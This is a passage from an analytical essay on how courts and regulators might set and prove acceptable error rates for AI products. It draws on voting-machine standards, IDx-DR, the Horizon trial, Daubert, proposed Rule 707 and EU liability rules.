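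Survey answers also depend on what people know. An abstract question about acceptable errors leaves out the price, the alternatives and the harm each error causes, all of which a court would consider. A better survey would describe typical errors and offer shopkeepers realistic choices, such as an assistant that misfiles 2% of invoices for £20 a month or one that misfiles 0.5% for £60. This would be close to the Australian test, which is based on a hypothetical buyer who knows about hidden defects. If 70% chose the cheaper assistant, the seller would have good evidence that a 2% rate was acceptable at that price, but the result would be much less helpful in deciding whether 3% was too high.

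Surveys are stronger evidence of what customers believed. If most people who saw an advertisement thought "automatic bookkeeping" meant they would not have to check the entries, the seller would struggle to argue that everybody expected to check them. Evidence that customers trust AI can therefore help a buyer, even if their trust is misplaced. The seller could reply that a clear warning should have corrected that misplaced trust.

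The date of a survey matters because expectations change with the products on sale. The Copenhagen staff answered before ChatGPT existed. If the usual error rate for bookkeeping assistants fell from 2% to 0.5%, an earlier survey would probably understate what buyers now expect. Where every product is poor, people get used to errors and say they accept them. Measured human error rates are a useful check on these answers because a competent bookkeeper's accuracy is unlikely to change much from year to year.

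## Numerical reliability limits already used in law and commerce

Consumer quality rules do not set an acceptable error rate, but regulators and industries that deal with unavoidable errors have often had to choose one. Their limits range from one error in 500,000 to more than one in ten. The limit depends mostly on what happens after an error and how much testing is feasible.

| Field | Limit | One failure | Test | If the product misses the limit |
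|---|---|---|---|---|
| US voting machines | 1 in 500,000 | A misread ballot position | A long count of known ballots | No certification |
| AI that detects diabetic eye disease | 85% sensitivity, 82.5% specificity | A wrongly classified patient | A trial against expert graders | Regulator can refuse to authorise it |
| Ground cinnamon | Under 400 insect fragments per 50 g | A fragment | A laboratory count | Regulator can treat it as adulterated |
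| Batches of goods (ISO 2859) | Agreed by the parties, such as 1% | A defective item | A random sample | Buyer can reject the batch |
| Industrial safety systems (IEC 61508, level 3) | 1 in 1,000 | The system does not act when needed | Calculation and expert assessment | Redesign or extra protection |

### Voting machines

The Help America Vote Act of 2002 requires voting systems in US federal elections to meet an error limit. The standard it adopted measures errors per ballot position, meaning each place where a voter could make a mark. Reading an empty oval as a vote is therefore an error, but voters' own mistakes are not counted. The standard sets a target of no more than one error in ten million positions, and the test should reject machines that make one in 500,000.

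The drafters wanted machine errors to be extremely unlikely to change the result of even a very close election. In a town with 10,000 ballots of 100 positions each, a machine at the target rate would make about one error every ten elections, while a machine at the test limit would make about two per election.

The standard has two figures because proving the target takes a very long test. An error-free test would need about 30 million positions to support a rate below one in ten million, but only about 1.5 million to support one below one in 500,000. Under the guidelines announced in the Federal Register (2006), which came with an updated appendix on error rates, a machine passes if it reads 1,549,703 positions without an error and fails if it makes one in the first 26,997. If the first error comes between those points, the machine must read 3,126,404 positions in total without another. These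 thresholds come from a formula that limits both the producer's risk and the consumer's risk to about 5%.

A later version of the guidelines changed the limit to one error in 125,000 votes, where the earlier limit had counted ballot positions. The new rate was four times as high, but the drafters estimated that voters fill in about a quarter of the positions, so the standard was no weaker.

The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Standards and Guidelines for Voting Systems* explains that the federal testing programme is voluntary, although many state laws require it. According to an FAQ by voting machine manufacturers, published by Hart InterCivic, 38 states and Washington, D.C., use some part of the guidelines in their own certification. A manufacturer whose machine fails would therefore lose much of its market.

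### An AI that diagnoses eye disease

In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first medical AI allowed to make a diagnosis without a doctor checking the images. It examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness. The FDA's decision summary, reposted in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, gives thresholds of 85% for sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom the system detects) and 82.5% for specificity (the share of people without it whom the system clears).

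The trial's statistical test was whether sensitivity was above 75% and specificity above 77.5%, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). The trial did not have to prove those higher figures with high confidence; they reflected regulatory requirements and the number of patients IDx expected to enrol. IDx, which made the system, paid for the trial, but an outside company locked the software and held the results until the end.

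The system detected 173 of the 198 patients with the disease, a sensitivity of 87.4%. The lower confidence bound was 81.1%, so the true sensitivity could have been below 85%. If the FDA had required the lower bound to exceed 85%, a trial that found the same sensitivity would have needed about 730 patients with the disease, and perhaps 3,000 patients in total. Specificity was 89.5%, and its lower bound of 86.5% was above the threshold for specificity.

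At a sensitivity of 87.4%, the system missed about one in eight patients who had the disease. Earlier studies had found that ophthalmologists examining the eye directly detected between 33% and 73% of cases by the same standard. Fewer than half of people with diabetes have the recommended eye examinations, so for many patients the alternative was no examination. Most of the cases the system missed were less urgent, and it found 37 of the 38 patients whose retinal photographs showed sight-threatening disease.

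An almost identical version had achieved 97% sensitivity in the laboratory. The clinic trial used a stricter reference standard, and clinic staff with four hours of training took the photographs. The system also returned no diagnosis for 33 patients, ten of whom had the disease, because their images were too poor. The trial reported these failures separately from accuracy.

The FDA's regulation for such products requires confidence intervals for every performance measure but sets no minimum sensitivity. It bars companies from treating several images of one patient as independent without justification. The label must summarise the test results, and the company must have a protocol for deciding which product changes could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* reports that, for a later version, the company used data from the original trial and obtained a sensitivity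 of 87.7% and a specificity of 90.1%. The FDA accepted that version as substantially equivalent to its predecessor.

### Insect fragments and batches of goods

Some food contains insects, mould and rodent hairs however carefully people grow and process it. The FDA's *Food Defect Levels Handbook* sets limits on such defects where they pose no health hazard, because producing food without them would be economically impractical. Ground cinnamon exceeds its limit if it averages 400 or more insect fragments per 50 grams. The limit for chocolate is 60 per 100 grams, averaged over six samples. For cherries, the limit is 7% of pieces for rot and 4% for damage by insects other than maggots.

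The FDA states that average defect levels in food are much lower than these limits, and that manufacturers should not assume they need only stay just below them. It can act against poor manufacturing practice even when the food is within the limits. The current regulation, reposted in CustomsMobile's *Defect action levels*, requires producers to reduce defects to the lowest level currently feasible and prohibits them from mixing a bad batch with a good one to bring down the average. A similar rule for AI products would stop a seller from hiding an 11% error rate on handwritten invoices in a 2% average.

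ISO 2859 is an international standard for inspecting batches of goods. The buyer and seller choose an acceptance quality limit, and the standard's tables give the sample size and the number of defects the buyer will accept. Importers of consumer goods often allow 4% of items to have minor defects, 2.5% to have major ones, and none to have dangerous ones.

For a batch of 2,000 items and a limit of 1% defective, the ordinary plan is to inspect 125 items and accept the batch if no more than three are defective. A batch with 1% defective items has a 96% chance of passing. The chance falls to 76% if 2% are defective and 12% if 5% are. The plan therefore protects a good supplier better than it protects the buyer of a single batch.

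Buyers get more protection over a series of batches. If two out of five consecutive batches fail, the buyer switches to a stricter plan that allows only two defects in 125 items. A batch with 2% defective items then has a 54% chance of passing. After repeated failures, the buyer can stop accepting batches altogether. Like the FDA's food limits, the agreed figure does not entitle the supplier to knowingly deliver defective items.

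This method would suit a subscription fairly well. Each month, a bookkeeper could check 125 random entries from all the invoices an assistant filed for its customers. A seller whose assistant regularly misfiled 5% would soon fail the check, though passing would not prove that the error rate was below 1%.

### Safety systems that seldom have to act

IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels for electronic safety systems, such as one that closes a valve when the pressure in a tank becomes dangerous. For systems that rarely have to act, level 1 allows one failure in every 10 to 100 times the system is needed. Each higher level is ten times stricter, so level 4 allows one failure in every 10,000 to 100,000 times.

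Engineers choose the level by working backwards from the accident they want to prevent. Suppose the pressure in a tank becomes dangerous once every ten years, and the company decides it can tolerate one explosion every 20,000 years. The safety system may then fail on at most one in 2,000 of these occasions, which puts it in level 3. If another device prevented nine out of ten of these explosions, the safety system could fail on up to one in 200 occasions, and level 2 would be enough.

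A failure rate of 2% falls within level 1, but a bookkeeping assistant with that rate would not necessarily meet the standard, because the numerical calculation mainly covers hardware components that fail at random. Engineers cannot calculate how many design mistakes remain in software, so for software the standard prescribes methods of design, checking and testing that become stricter at each level. An assessor then reviews the evidence.

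An AI model's errors are more like design mistakes than failures of worn-out components, so this method offers no easy way to give a model a safety level. It is more useful for deciding how reliable the protection around the model must be. For example, a rule that blocks oversized payments must be more reliable if the model proposes them more often or if the shop could lose more money.

### "Appropriate" accuracy in the EU AI Act

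Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout their life. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Article 9 requires the provider to define metrics and probabilistic thresholds suited to the system's purpose, then test the system against them. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

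So the Act requires a number but lets the provider propose it. A regulator could still reject a 70% threshold as inappropriate for a system that screens job applicants, but would need some basis other than the Act for deciding what was appropriate. Article 15 would not apply to most bookkeeping assistants, because they fall outside the high-risk categories, which include recruitment, credit scoring and some safety components.

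These duties were to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Commission had asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to produce them by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. A provider that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. But a general standard on accuracy would have to cover exam marking as well as border checks, so it is more likely to explain how to choose and test a threshold than to set one. Standards for individual products could be more specific.

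### The careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for authorised self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The regulator can suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation, so the standard still matters after the vehicle goes on sale.

This is stricter than matching the average driver, because average crash rates include crashes by drunk or tired drivers. It is also harder to measure, because nobody keeps separate crash statistics for careful drivers. Even to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was below Britain's average of roughly five per billion vehicle miles, a fleet would need to drive about 600 million miles without a death.

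Regulators will therefore have to rely partly on more frequent events, such as minor collisions, and on simulated emergencies. A vehicle could be better than a careful driver at keeping its distance but worse at following a police officer's hand signals. The Act does not specify how much weight each ability should have.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot that lets an AI from Nolla Health issue first prescriptions for acne. The service starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The AI can choose only from approved topical treatments, and the service does not cover severe acne.

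ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes how physician oversight loosens. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient gets it. For the next 500, the AI issues prescriptions itself, and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians review only a weekly sample.

If the physicians found no errors in 500 independent cases, they could claim with 95% confidence that the error rate was below about 0.6%. After only the first 100 cases, they could claim only that it was below about 3%. A system that made a mistake with one patient in 200 would still have an 8% chance of making no errors in 500 cases.

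The reviews are unlikely to show complete agreement, though. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its treatment recommendations in real cases. If they disagreed with 3%, the chance of no disagreement among 100 patients would be about 5%, and 500 patients would produce about 15 disagreements. Some of these would be matters of preference, such as a choice between two suitable creams. The state needs a rule for separating preferences from errors, and a maximum number of errors allowed before the system can move to the next stage. ASCO AI in Oncology describes the stages by the number of patients and mentions no maximum.

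Even 500 correct prescriptions would provide little evidence about rare harm. If a treatment caused a dangerous reaction in one patient in 10,000, the chance of seeing any such reactions among 500 patients would be about 5%. Limiting the pilot to topical treatments for milder acne probably reduces the risk of serious harm more than the reviews do.

Utah had already started a pilot with the company Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that physicians must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and then about 10% of the rest. But Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes immediate review for the first 250 patients and later review for the next 1,000. If physicians found no errors in 250 renewals of blood pressure drugs, that would support an error rate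 below 1.2% for those drugs, but the same result from 250 patients taking many kinds of drug would show much less about any one kind. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) reports that physicians were still approving every renewal in April 2026.

Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires monthly reports on how often physicians agree with the AI, with separate figures for renewals it accepts and refuses. If Doctronic fails to meet its obligations and has no adequate plan to fix this, the agreement ends and the state can enforce its licensing laws as usual.

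The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to exclude or limit liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by its AI's outputs, so a patient given a bad prescription could still sue. The agreement also states that Utah is not endorsing the product, so Nolla could not treat the state's permission as proof that its AI was accurate enough.

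### Guarantees and insurance

Most numerical promises in software contracts concern availability. A cloud provider may guarantee that a service will be available 99.9% of the time, which allows about 43 minutes of interruption in a 30-day month, and give the customer a credit for any month in which it misses the target. Such a guarantee doesn't cover whether the service's output is correct, so a bookkeeping assistant that was always available could misfile every invoice without breaching it.

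Some sellers promise to pay for particular errors. Intuit offers to pay any penalty and interest that a customer owes because of a calculation error in its tax program, TurboTax. The offer covers arithmetic, which ordinary code does very reliably, and excludes mistakes in what the customer entered. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that the maker of IDx-DR takes on more risk by contractually accepting liability in place of the clinician, and describes this as exceptional.

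Insurers can back a vendor's promise that its AI model will perform at an agreed level. Since 2018, the reinsurer Munich Re has sold a policy called aiSure, which covers the vendor's losses if the model falls short of the level guaranteed to customers. Another company, Armilla, began offering cover through Lloyd's of London in 2025, and gave the example of a chatbot whose accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. These offers show that some insurers will put a price on AI errors, but not that the insured products are accurate.

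Ge and Zhu (2023), in *AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System*, model the insurer's risk as

total loss = number of users × (loss from ordinary errors + loss from unpredictable behaviour)

They treat the two kinds of diagnostic error separately because the costs differ. For a false positive in a Covid test, for example, they count the work a healthy person loses while isolating, estimated at 20% of normal productivity. The number of users also matters because software can repeat an error quickly. In the figures they cite, an AI took 0.744 minutes to read a scan and a doctor took 3.623 minutes, so a faulty AI could misdiagnose almost five times as many patients as a doctor in the same time.

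The same method can price bookkeeping errors. A shop with 40 invoices a week has 2,080 a year. At an error rate of 2% and a cost of £10 per error, it would lose about £416 a year. An insurer that covered every error would have to charge the shop about £35 a month before adding its own costs, and that premium could easily be more than the subscription.

A policy that paid £10 for each error above a 3% rate would be much cheaper. At a true rate of 2%, only about one shop in 1,000 would exceed 3% in a year by chance. But if an update raised the error rate to 5% for a year, the insurer would owe each shop about £416. Because all the shops use the same model, an insurer covering 1,000 of them would owe about £416,000, and covering more of them would not spread this risk.

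Insurance can also weaken the vendor's incentive to improve. In Ge and Zhu's model, the insurer sees the losses but not the vendor's effort to prevent them. The insurer can respond by covering only part of each loss. It could also require regular tests, which would give customers better evidence of the error rate than an advertisement.

### When a number is possible

The successful limits apply to narrow tasks. A voting machine reads marks, and IDx-DR looks for one disease in images from a specified camera. People also agreed on how to test performance on these tasks and had some idea of how much harm an error would do, even if they could not always express it in money. Article 15 covers too many tasks for a single figure to suit them all. The British driving standard covers a clearer task but still needs an agreed test.

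A bookkeeping assistant meets these conditions fairly well. The seller could limit a promise to typed invoices in one language, an independent bookkeeper could check a random sample, and shops could estimate what each kind of error costs them. The main obstacle is that nobody has had a strong enough reason to agree on a figure. Safety regulators have little interest in misfiled invoices, and a customer paying £20 a month cannot negotiate her own inspection plan.

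A trade association could publish a code that sets a maximum error rate, a sampling method and a standard refund for exceeding that rate. EU courts would have to consider the code in consumer claims if no technical standard existed. The association would need to include buyers as well as sellers, because sellers alone might choose a limit that every product already met.

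## What courts would accept as proof of reliability

Agreeing on an error limit and a sampling method would settle most arguments about proof in advance, but few buyers of AI products have agreed on either. Without them, a court would have to rely on records, test results and expert witnesses, as an English court did in a long dispute over the Post Office's accounting software.

### The trial of the Horizon software

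In *Bates v Post Office*, 584 current and former subpostmasters, who ran local post office branches, sued the Post Office over Horizon, the computer system that calculated how much cash and stock each branch should have. If a branch had less, the Post Office usually held the subpostmaster responsible. The subpostmasters blamed software faults for the shortfalls, while the Post Office blamed carelessness or crime. In *Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”*, the trial judge, Fraser (2019), had to decide whether bugs could have caused false shortfalls, but not yet which subpostmasters had suffered them.

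The Post Office accepted that no system was perfect but insisted that Horizon was "robust". It had used the word for years, but needed more time when the judge, Fraser, asked both sides to define it at the end of the trial. The claimants thought the word was more public relations than engineering. Fraser defined robustness as how effectively a system manages the risks of its imperfections and their consequences. This definition contains no failure rate, so he still had to judge how much imperfection was acceptable.

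The Post Office's expert, Robert Worden, also gave Horizon credit for safeguards outside the software, such as subpostmasters noticing wrong entries in their accounts. The seller of a bookkeeping assistant could similarly argue that its product is reliable because shopkeepers catch the mistakes, but that would count the customer's work as a feature of the product.

Worden's main argument was statistical. Branches had produced about three million monthly accounts since 2000, and each known bug had affected only a few of them. He calculated that a bug was very unlikely to have distorted any one claimant's accounts in a given month, and that bugs could explain only a very small part of the losses.

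The claimants' expert, Jason Coyne, relied mainly on the records of Fujitsu, the company that ran Horizon. Fujitsu's Known Error Log and its engineers' support tickets described faults that had affected branches' accounts, although the Post Office had argued in its written defence that the log dealt with minor issues and, as far as it knew, contained nothing that could affect those accounts. In one fault, the screen failed to clear after a branch recorded a delivery of cash, and each further press of the enter key recorded the same cash again. This fault had affected 88 branches by the time Fujitsu investigated it in 2015.

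The judge preferred Coyne's evidence. The logs recorded actual events, and engineers had written them at the time for their own use. Worden's calculation depended on assumptions about how many bugs existed, how many branches each had affected and how typical the claimants were. The judge found that the version of Horizon in use until 2010 was far from robust and that its successor's robustness was doubtful, but that the version in use since 2017 was much better.

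Even if Worden's figures were right, his argument is open to another criticism, because the claimants were not a random sample of subpostmasters. Suppose one monthly account in 10,000 showed a false shortfall. The risk to any one branch in a given month would be negligible, but three million accounts would include about 300 false shortfalls, and the people who suffered them would be the most likely to sue. The claimants argued in their written case that even the small chance of error the Post Office admitted would probably produce the pattern they were complaining about. The seller of an AI assistant would repeat Worden's mistake if it answered a complaint about one missing payment by pointing out that 98% of entries are correct.

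By the time of the judgment, the two sides had together spent about £27 million on claims then worth about £18.7 million. That is roughly £46,000 in costs per claimant, for claims averaging £32,000. A shopkeeper who loses a few hundred pounds a year to misfiled invoices would need much cheaper evidence.

### The American test for expert evidence

In American federal courts, an expert's opinion must satisfy Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence before a jury can hear it. The party offering the opinion must show that it will help the jury, that it rests on sufficient facts or data, and that the expert reliably applied reliable methods to the case. Many courts had been treating these requirements as points for the jury to weigh, according to the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). A 2023 amendment therefore made explicit in the rule that the judge must find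 it more likely than not that the requirements are met.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court listed factors judges can consider when deciding whether expert scientific testimony is reliable enough to admit. They include whether anyone has tested the method, whether other specialists have reviewed it, whether standards control its use, whether the field generally accepts it, and its known or potential error rate. The list is flexible, and the Court set no maximum error rate.

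In a dispute about an AI product, the error rate in *Daubert* is that of the expert's method, not the product. An expert who reports that a bookkeeping assistant misfiles 5% of invoices must explain how often her grading is wrong and how far the error rate in her sample could be from the true rate. Her method can be reliable even if the product is not. If she used a language model to grade the entries and never checked its grades against a bookkeeper's, a judge could exclude her opinion even if the 5% figure was right.

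Small claims courts usually apply looser rules, and a customer there may not need an expert. Jake Moffatt proved what Air Canada's chatbot had said with a screenshot.

### Five kinds of evidence

The opposing party would object that a benchmark score for the underlying model measures the wrong thing. *Daubert* requires an expert's evidence to fit the issue in dispute, and a model's success at coding problems or counting coffee mugs is little help in deciding how often one product misfiles invoices. The opposing party could also attack known faults in benchmarks, such as leaked answers. A benchmark with a published method could still support a narrower point, for instance that leading models often misread photographs.

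The seller's internal evaluation is more relevant because it covers the product itself, perhaps on thousands of real documents. If the seller relies on it, the buyer's lawyer will ask who chose the invoices, who graded them and how many less favourable tests the seller left out, and the seller will need a witness who can answer. An unfavourable internal evaluation, such as one showing a 5% error rate, is probably the best single document a buyer could find. Under the federal rules, the seller cannot exclude its own statements as hearsay when the buyer offers them, and it would struggle to attack its own test credibly.

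An independent auditor has less reason to favour the seller, although it matters who paid for the audit and who chose the questions. The auditor may have tested an earlier version of the assistant, or tested it on typed invoices when the buyer's are handwritten. The grading standard is also a weak point, as it was in the audit of AI-written doctors' notes. The auditor would normally have to testify, because a report offered alone to prove the error rate is hearsay. The parties could avoid many of these problems by agreeing on an auditor, a sample and a grading rule. A federal judge can also appoint a neutral expert.

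Usage logs are the closest equivalent of the records that decided the Horizon trial. Suppose a shopkeeper checks the assistant's entries against a year's 2,080 invoices and finds 104 entries wrong, or 5%. If the errors are independent, the 95% confidence interval is 4.1% to 6.0%, so a seller who promised an error rate of 2% could hardly blame bad luck. The seller could still argue that her invoices were unusually difficult or that she photographed them badly. She can testify about the errors she saw, but would probably need an expert to estimate the error rate for other customers from them.

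Logs that record only complaints or corrections are much weaker evidence, because they omit the errors nobody noticed. A genuine log can also be wrong. The federal rules let a technician certify that a record came from a particular computer system, but as Furman notes, this does not establish that the record's contents are reliable.

Running the disputed request again looks simple, but the results are easy to misread. If the assistant reads the invoice correctly the second time, the first error still happened. If it makes the same mistake in 18 of 20 runs, the shopkeeper has good evidence that it can't handle that invoice, but very little evidence of its error rate on others. A seller who gets 20 correct runs out of 20 has shown with 95% confidence only that the chance of an error on that invoice is below about 14%. The reruns also have to use the same version, instructions and documents,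 and someone has to set the number of runs beforehand so that neither side can keep trying until it gets the answer it wants.

### How sure a court has to be

Statisticians usually ask for 95% confidence, but a civil court asks whether a claim is more likely true than not. These standards can give different answers. Suppose a seller promises an error rate of no more than 2%, and a properly run test finds 14 errors in 500 invoices, or 2.8%. An assistant with a true error rate of exactly 2% would make at least 14 errors in about 13% of such tests, so the test does not show with 95% confidence that the seller broke its promise.

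If every possible error rate seemed equally likely before the test, though, the result would make it about 92% likely that the true rate is above 2%, and the buyer would easily meet the civil standard. The seller could reply that this starting assumption is unrealistic, perhaps because several earlier tests had found rates close to 1.5%, and the court should then take those tests into account. But the court should not reject the buyer's claim merely because the result was not statistically significant.

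Under Rule 702, the judge must also find it more likely than not that the buyer's expert used a reliable method, but the jury may still reject her conclusion. Proving that the rate is above 2% is enough only if the seller promised 2%. Under the general quality rules, the buyer must also persuade the court that the rate was too high.

### When the AI's output is itself the evidence

A shopkeeper might show a court that her AI assistant recorded a £190 invoice as £910. She is offering the entry as evidence of what the product did, not of the invoice amount, so the usual objections to unreliable evidence do not apply. They would apply if she used another AI model to grade 10,000 entries and offered its verdicts as proof that 4% were wrong.

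If an expert relies on an AI system's verdicts, Rule 702 covers them. The rule does not clearly apply if the witness only operated the system and does not know how it works. The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules drafted Rule 707 to close this gap by applying Rule 702's requirements to AI output that a party offers without an expert. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* mentions the committee's example of an AI diagnostic report offered in a malpractice case to show that a doctor missed a diagnosis.

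The proposal was open for public comment from August 2025 to February 2026. Some commentators thought there was no problem to solve yet. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that parties were already offering AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most thought the original term, "machine-generated" evidence, was too broad.

In May 2026, the committee revised the draft but decided not to advance it. The new version would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests and objective studies that found a low error rate, though the draft note does not specify how low the rate must be.

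The note also suggests that judges examine whether the training data represents the people or material in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether independent evaluators have access to it, and whether someone can reproduce or audit its output. If nobody can explain how a system reaches its results, the judge should usually exclude them, although an expert could overcome this by describing the training and proving a low error rate. The note has no legal force, but a lawyer preparing evidence about an AI product's reliability could usefully work through the same points.

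Rule 707 may never take effect. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest possible date more than three years away. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule was needed (LCJ, *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*), and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. Ontario is going ahead with its own civil rules on AI-generated evidence, and the text was reportedly due in November (Wilbur, 2026, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*).

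The law professor Jeffrey Bellin would extend the hearsay rule instead. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces his argument that no federal rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. A witness usually cannot repeat what another person said as proof that it is true, and Bellin would treat statements by an AI the same way, with exceptions for the more trustworthy kinds. The committee doubts that the hearsay rule is suitable, because the rule's remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI. Either approach would affect how a party could use another AI to prove an AI product's error rate, but neither would set an acceptable rate.

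### Who has to prove what

American sale law generally requires a buyer who has accepted goods to prove that they were not good enough. This is hard for the buyer of an AI product, because the seller has the model, the test results and the records of every other customer, while she has only her own invoices. Once she has sued, she can demand relevant documents from the seller, but only in proportion to what is at stake, and a judge is unlikely to order a large search over a few hundred dollars.

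EU consumers are better off than British ones because, if a fault becomes apparent during a subscription, Directive 2019/770 requires the trader to prove that the service met the required standard. So if an AI assistant misfiled several household bills, the consumer could leave the trader to produce evidence of the assistant's error rate. A British consumer must prove that the digital content fell short of the required standard, though the law generally treats a fault that appears within six months as present from the start.

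The European Union's new product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), goes further on disclosure, but for a different kind of claim. It applies to products, including software, that companies place on the market after 8 December 2026. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. A shopkeeper with misfiled invoices therefore has no claim under it, but someone whose AI photo organiser deleted her family pictures might, and the maker could not exclude its liability by contract.

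She would first present enough facts to make the claim plausible. The court must then order the maker to disclose the relevant evidence it has, limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and with trade secrets protected. It can also require the maker to present the evidence in an understandable form, which could matter a good deal if the evidence is a million lines of test results. If the maker does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

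The court also presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use. Deleting a user's photos without being asked would probably count as one. A fluent but wrong answer to a medical question is a harder case, because the system was working as it normally does. In such cases, a claimant can rely on a third presumption if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that a defect is likely. According to DataGuidance, she can show this difficulty without explaining how the AI system works.

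The maker can rebut all these presumptions, and an obvious way to try would be to present a well-run test that found a very low rate of dangerous errors. The directive would therefore benefit both companies that keep good records and their customers.

English criminal courts, by contrast, presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. EWI's *Call for evidence use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* explains that if a defendant shows the software may have been faulty, the prosecution must prove that it was working. Defendants in the Horizon cases could rarely show this because they did not have the error logs. According to Mayer Brown (2025), courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015, and an Act of Parliament quashed the convictions in 2024.

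The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked for views by April 2025 on changing the presumption. Any reform would cover software-generated evidence, including AI output, but probably not material that a device only records. The UK government blamed the convictions on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, which suggests that better disclosure might have prevented many of them even with the presumption in place. Probable Futures, a research group that studies probabilistic AI in policing and justice, argued that prosecutors and developers should have to prove a system's reliability, and that prosecutors should acknowledge its errors as evidence that can help the defence.

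The presumption is a particularly bad fit for probabilistic AI. A pocket calculator that is operating correctly gives the right answer, but a bookkeeping assistant with a 2% error rate can operate exactly as its developers intended and still misread an invoice. Presuming that it worked properly therefore doesn't establish that a given entry is correct. The review concerns criminal trials and would not change a shopkeeper's claim against her supplier, but she should be ready for the supplier to prove that its servers were running normally and argue that this answers her claim.

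### The version that no longer exists

A case can take years to reach trial, and the seller may have updated its assistant many times by then, so an expert who tests the current version would be testing a different product from the one in dispute. The seller may not have access to the old version if another company made the underlying model and has retired it.

If the shopkeeper kept the invoices and the entries, an expert can compare them years later to count the old model's mistakes, even if the model is no longer available. Saved conversations could serve the same purpose for a chatbot, provided the grader knows what the right answer was at the time. But without the old model, she can no longer run new tests, for example to find out whether a rival would have done better on the same invoices, or why the assistant misread them.

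Past records may also mix several versions. If the seller updated the assistant every month, a year's 2,080 invoices would include only about 173 for each version. At a 2% error rate, each version would have made three or four errors, far too few to show that the June update was worse than the May one. The yearly average would still be good evidence about the whole subscription, which is what she paid for.

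American courts can penalise a party that fails to take reasonable steps to keep electronic evidence once it expects a lawsuit. A buyer should therefore write to the seller early and ask it to keep the model version, instructions and logs from the relevant dates. If the seller retired the model before anyone complained, the court may make no allowance for the evidence the buyer is missing, as in *Hastings*. The EU directive has a similar gap because it requires a maker to disclose only the evidence at its disposal, so a company that keeps few records could have less to disclose than a more careful rival.

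Under the directive, a maker can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market. It cannot do so if a software update within its control caused the defect, so an AI company could not defend a harmful update by proving that the original version was safe.

### One wrong answer

A single misfiled invoice is enough to prove that the assistant made a mistake, and perhaps that the mistake cost the shop money, but it is very weak evidence of a high error rate. Suppose nine in ten assistants on the market misfile 2% of invoices and the rest misfile 10%. If a shopkeeper finds at least one error among a week's 40 invoices, the chance that she has a 10% assistant is only about 16%, because a 2% assistant makes at least one error in 55% of such weeks. If she finds exactly four errors, the chance rises to about 76%.

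Even four errors are weaker evidence of a high error rate if she is one of many customers. Among 10,000 shops using an assistant with a 2% error rate, about 82 would see four or more errors in a given week by luck alone, and those shops are the most likely to complain. In the Horizon case, this selection effect helped the claimants because it explained how rare bugs could have harmed hundreds of people. It helps the seller when the dispute is about the error rate, because a product can work as well as promised and still leave many customers angry.

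The shopkeeper can avoid the problem by choosing what to check before she knows the result. After a bad week, she could decide to check the next four weeks' invoices, 160 in all, and count every error. She would expect about three errors if the assistant's error rate was 2% and about 16 if it was 10%, so chance would rarely lead her to mistake one rate for the other.

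## Whether a general-purpose model can be held to a reliability level

A shopkeeper can judge her bookkeeping assistant by checking four weeks of invoices because she knows what the assistant is for. She could use a general chatbot instead, but other people pay for the same chatbot to write letters, explain tax rules or debug code, and its error rate differs from job to job. A court would have to decide which jobs count before it could decide whether the chatbot was reliable enough.

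### A product with almost every purpose

The quality standards depend heavily on a product's ordinary purposes. The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose model partly by its ability to competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", so such a model could have hundreds of ordinary purposes.

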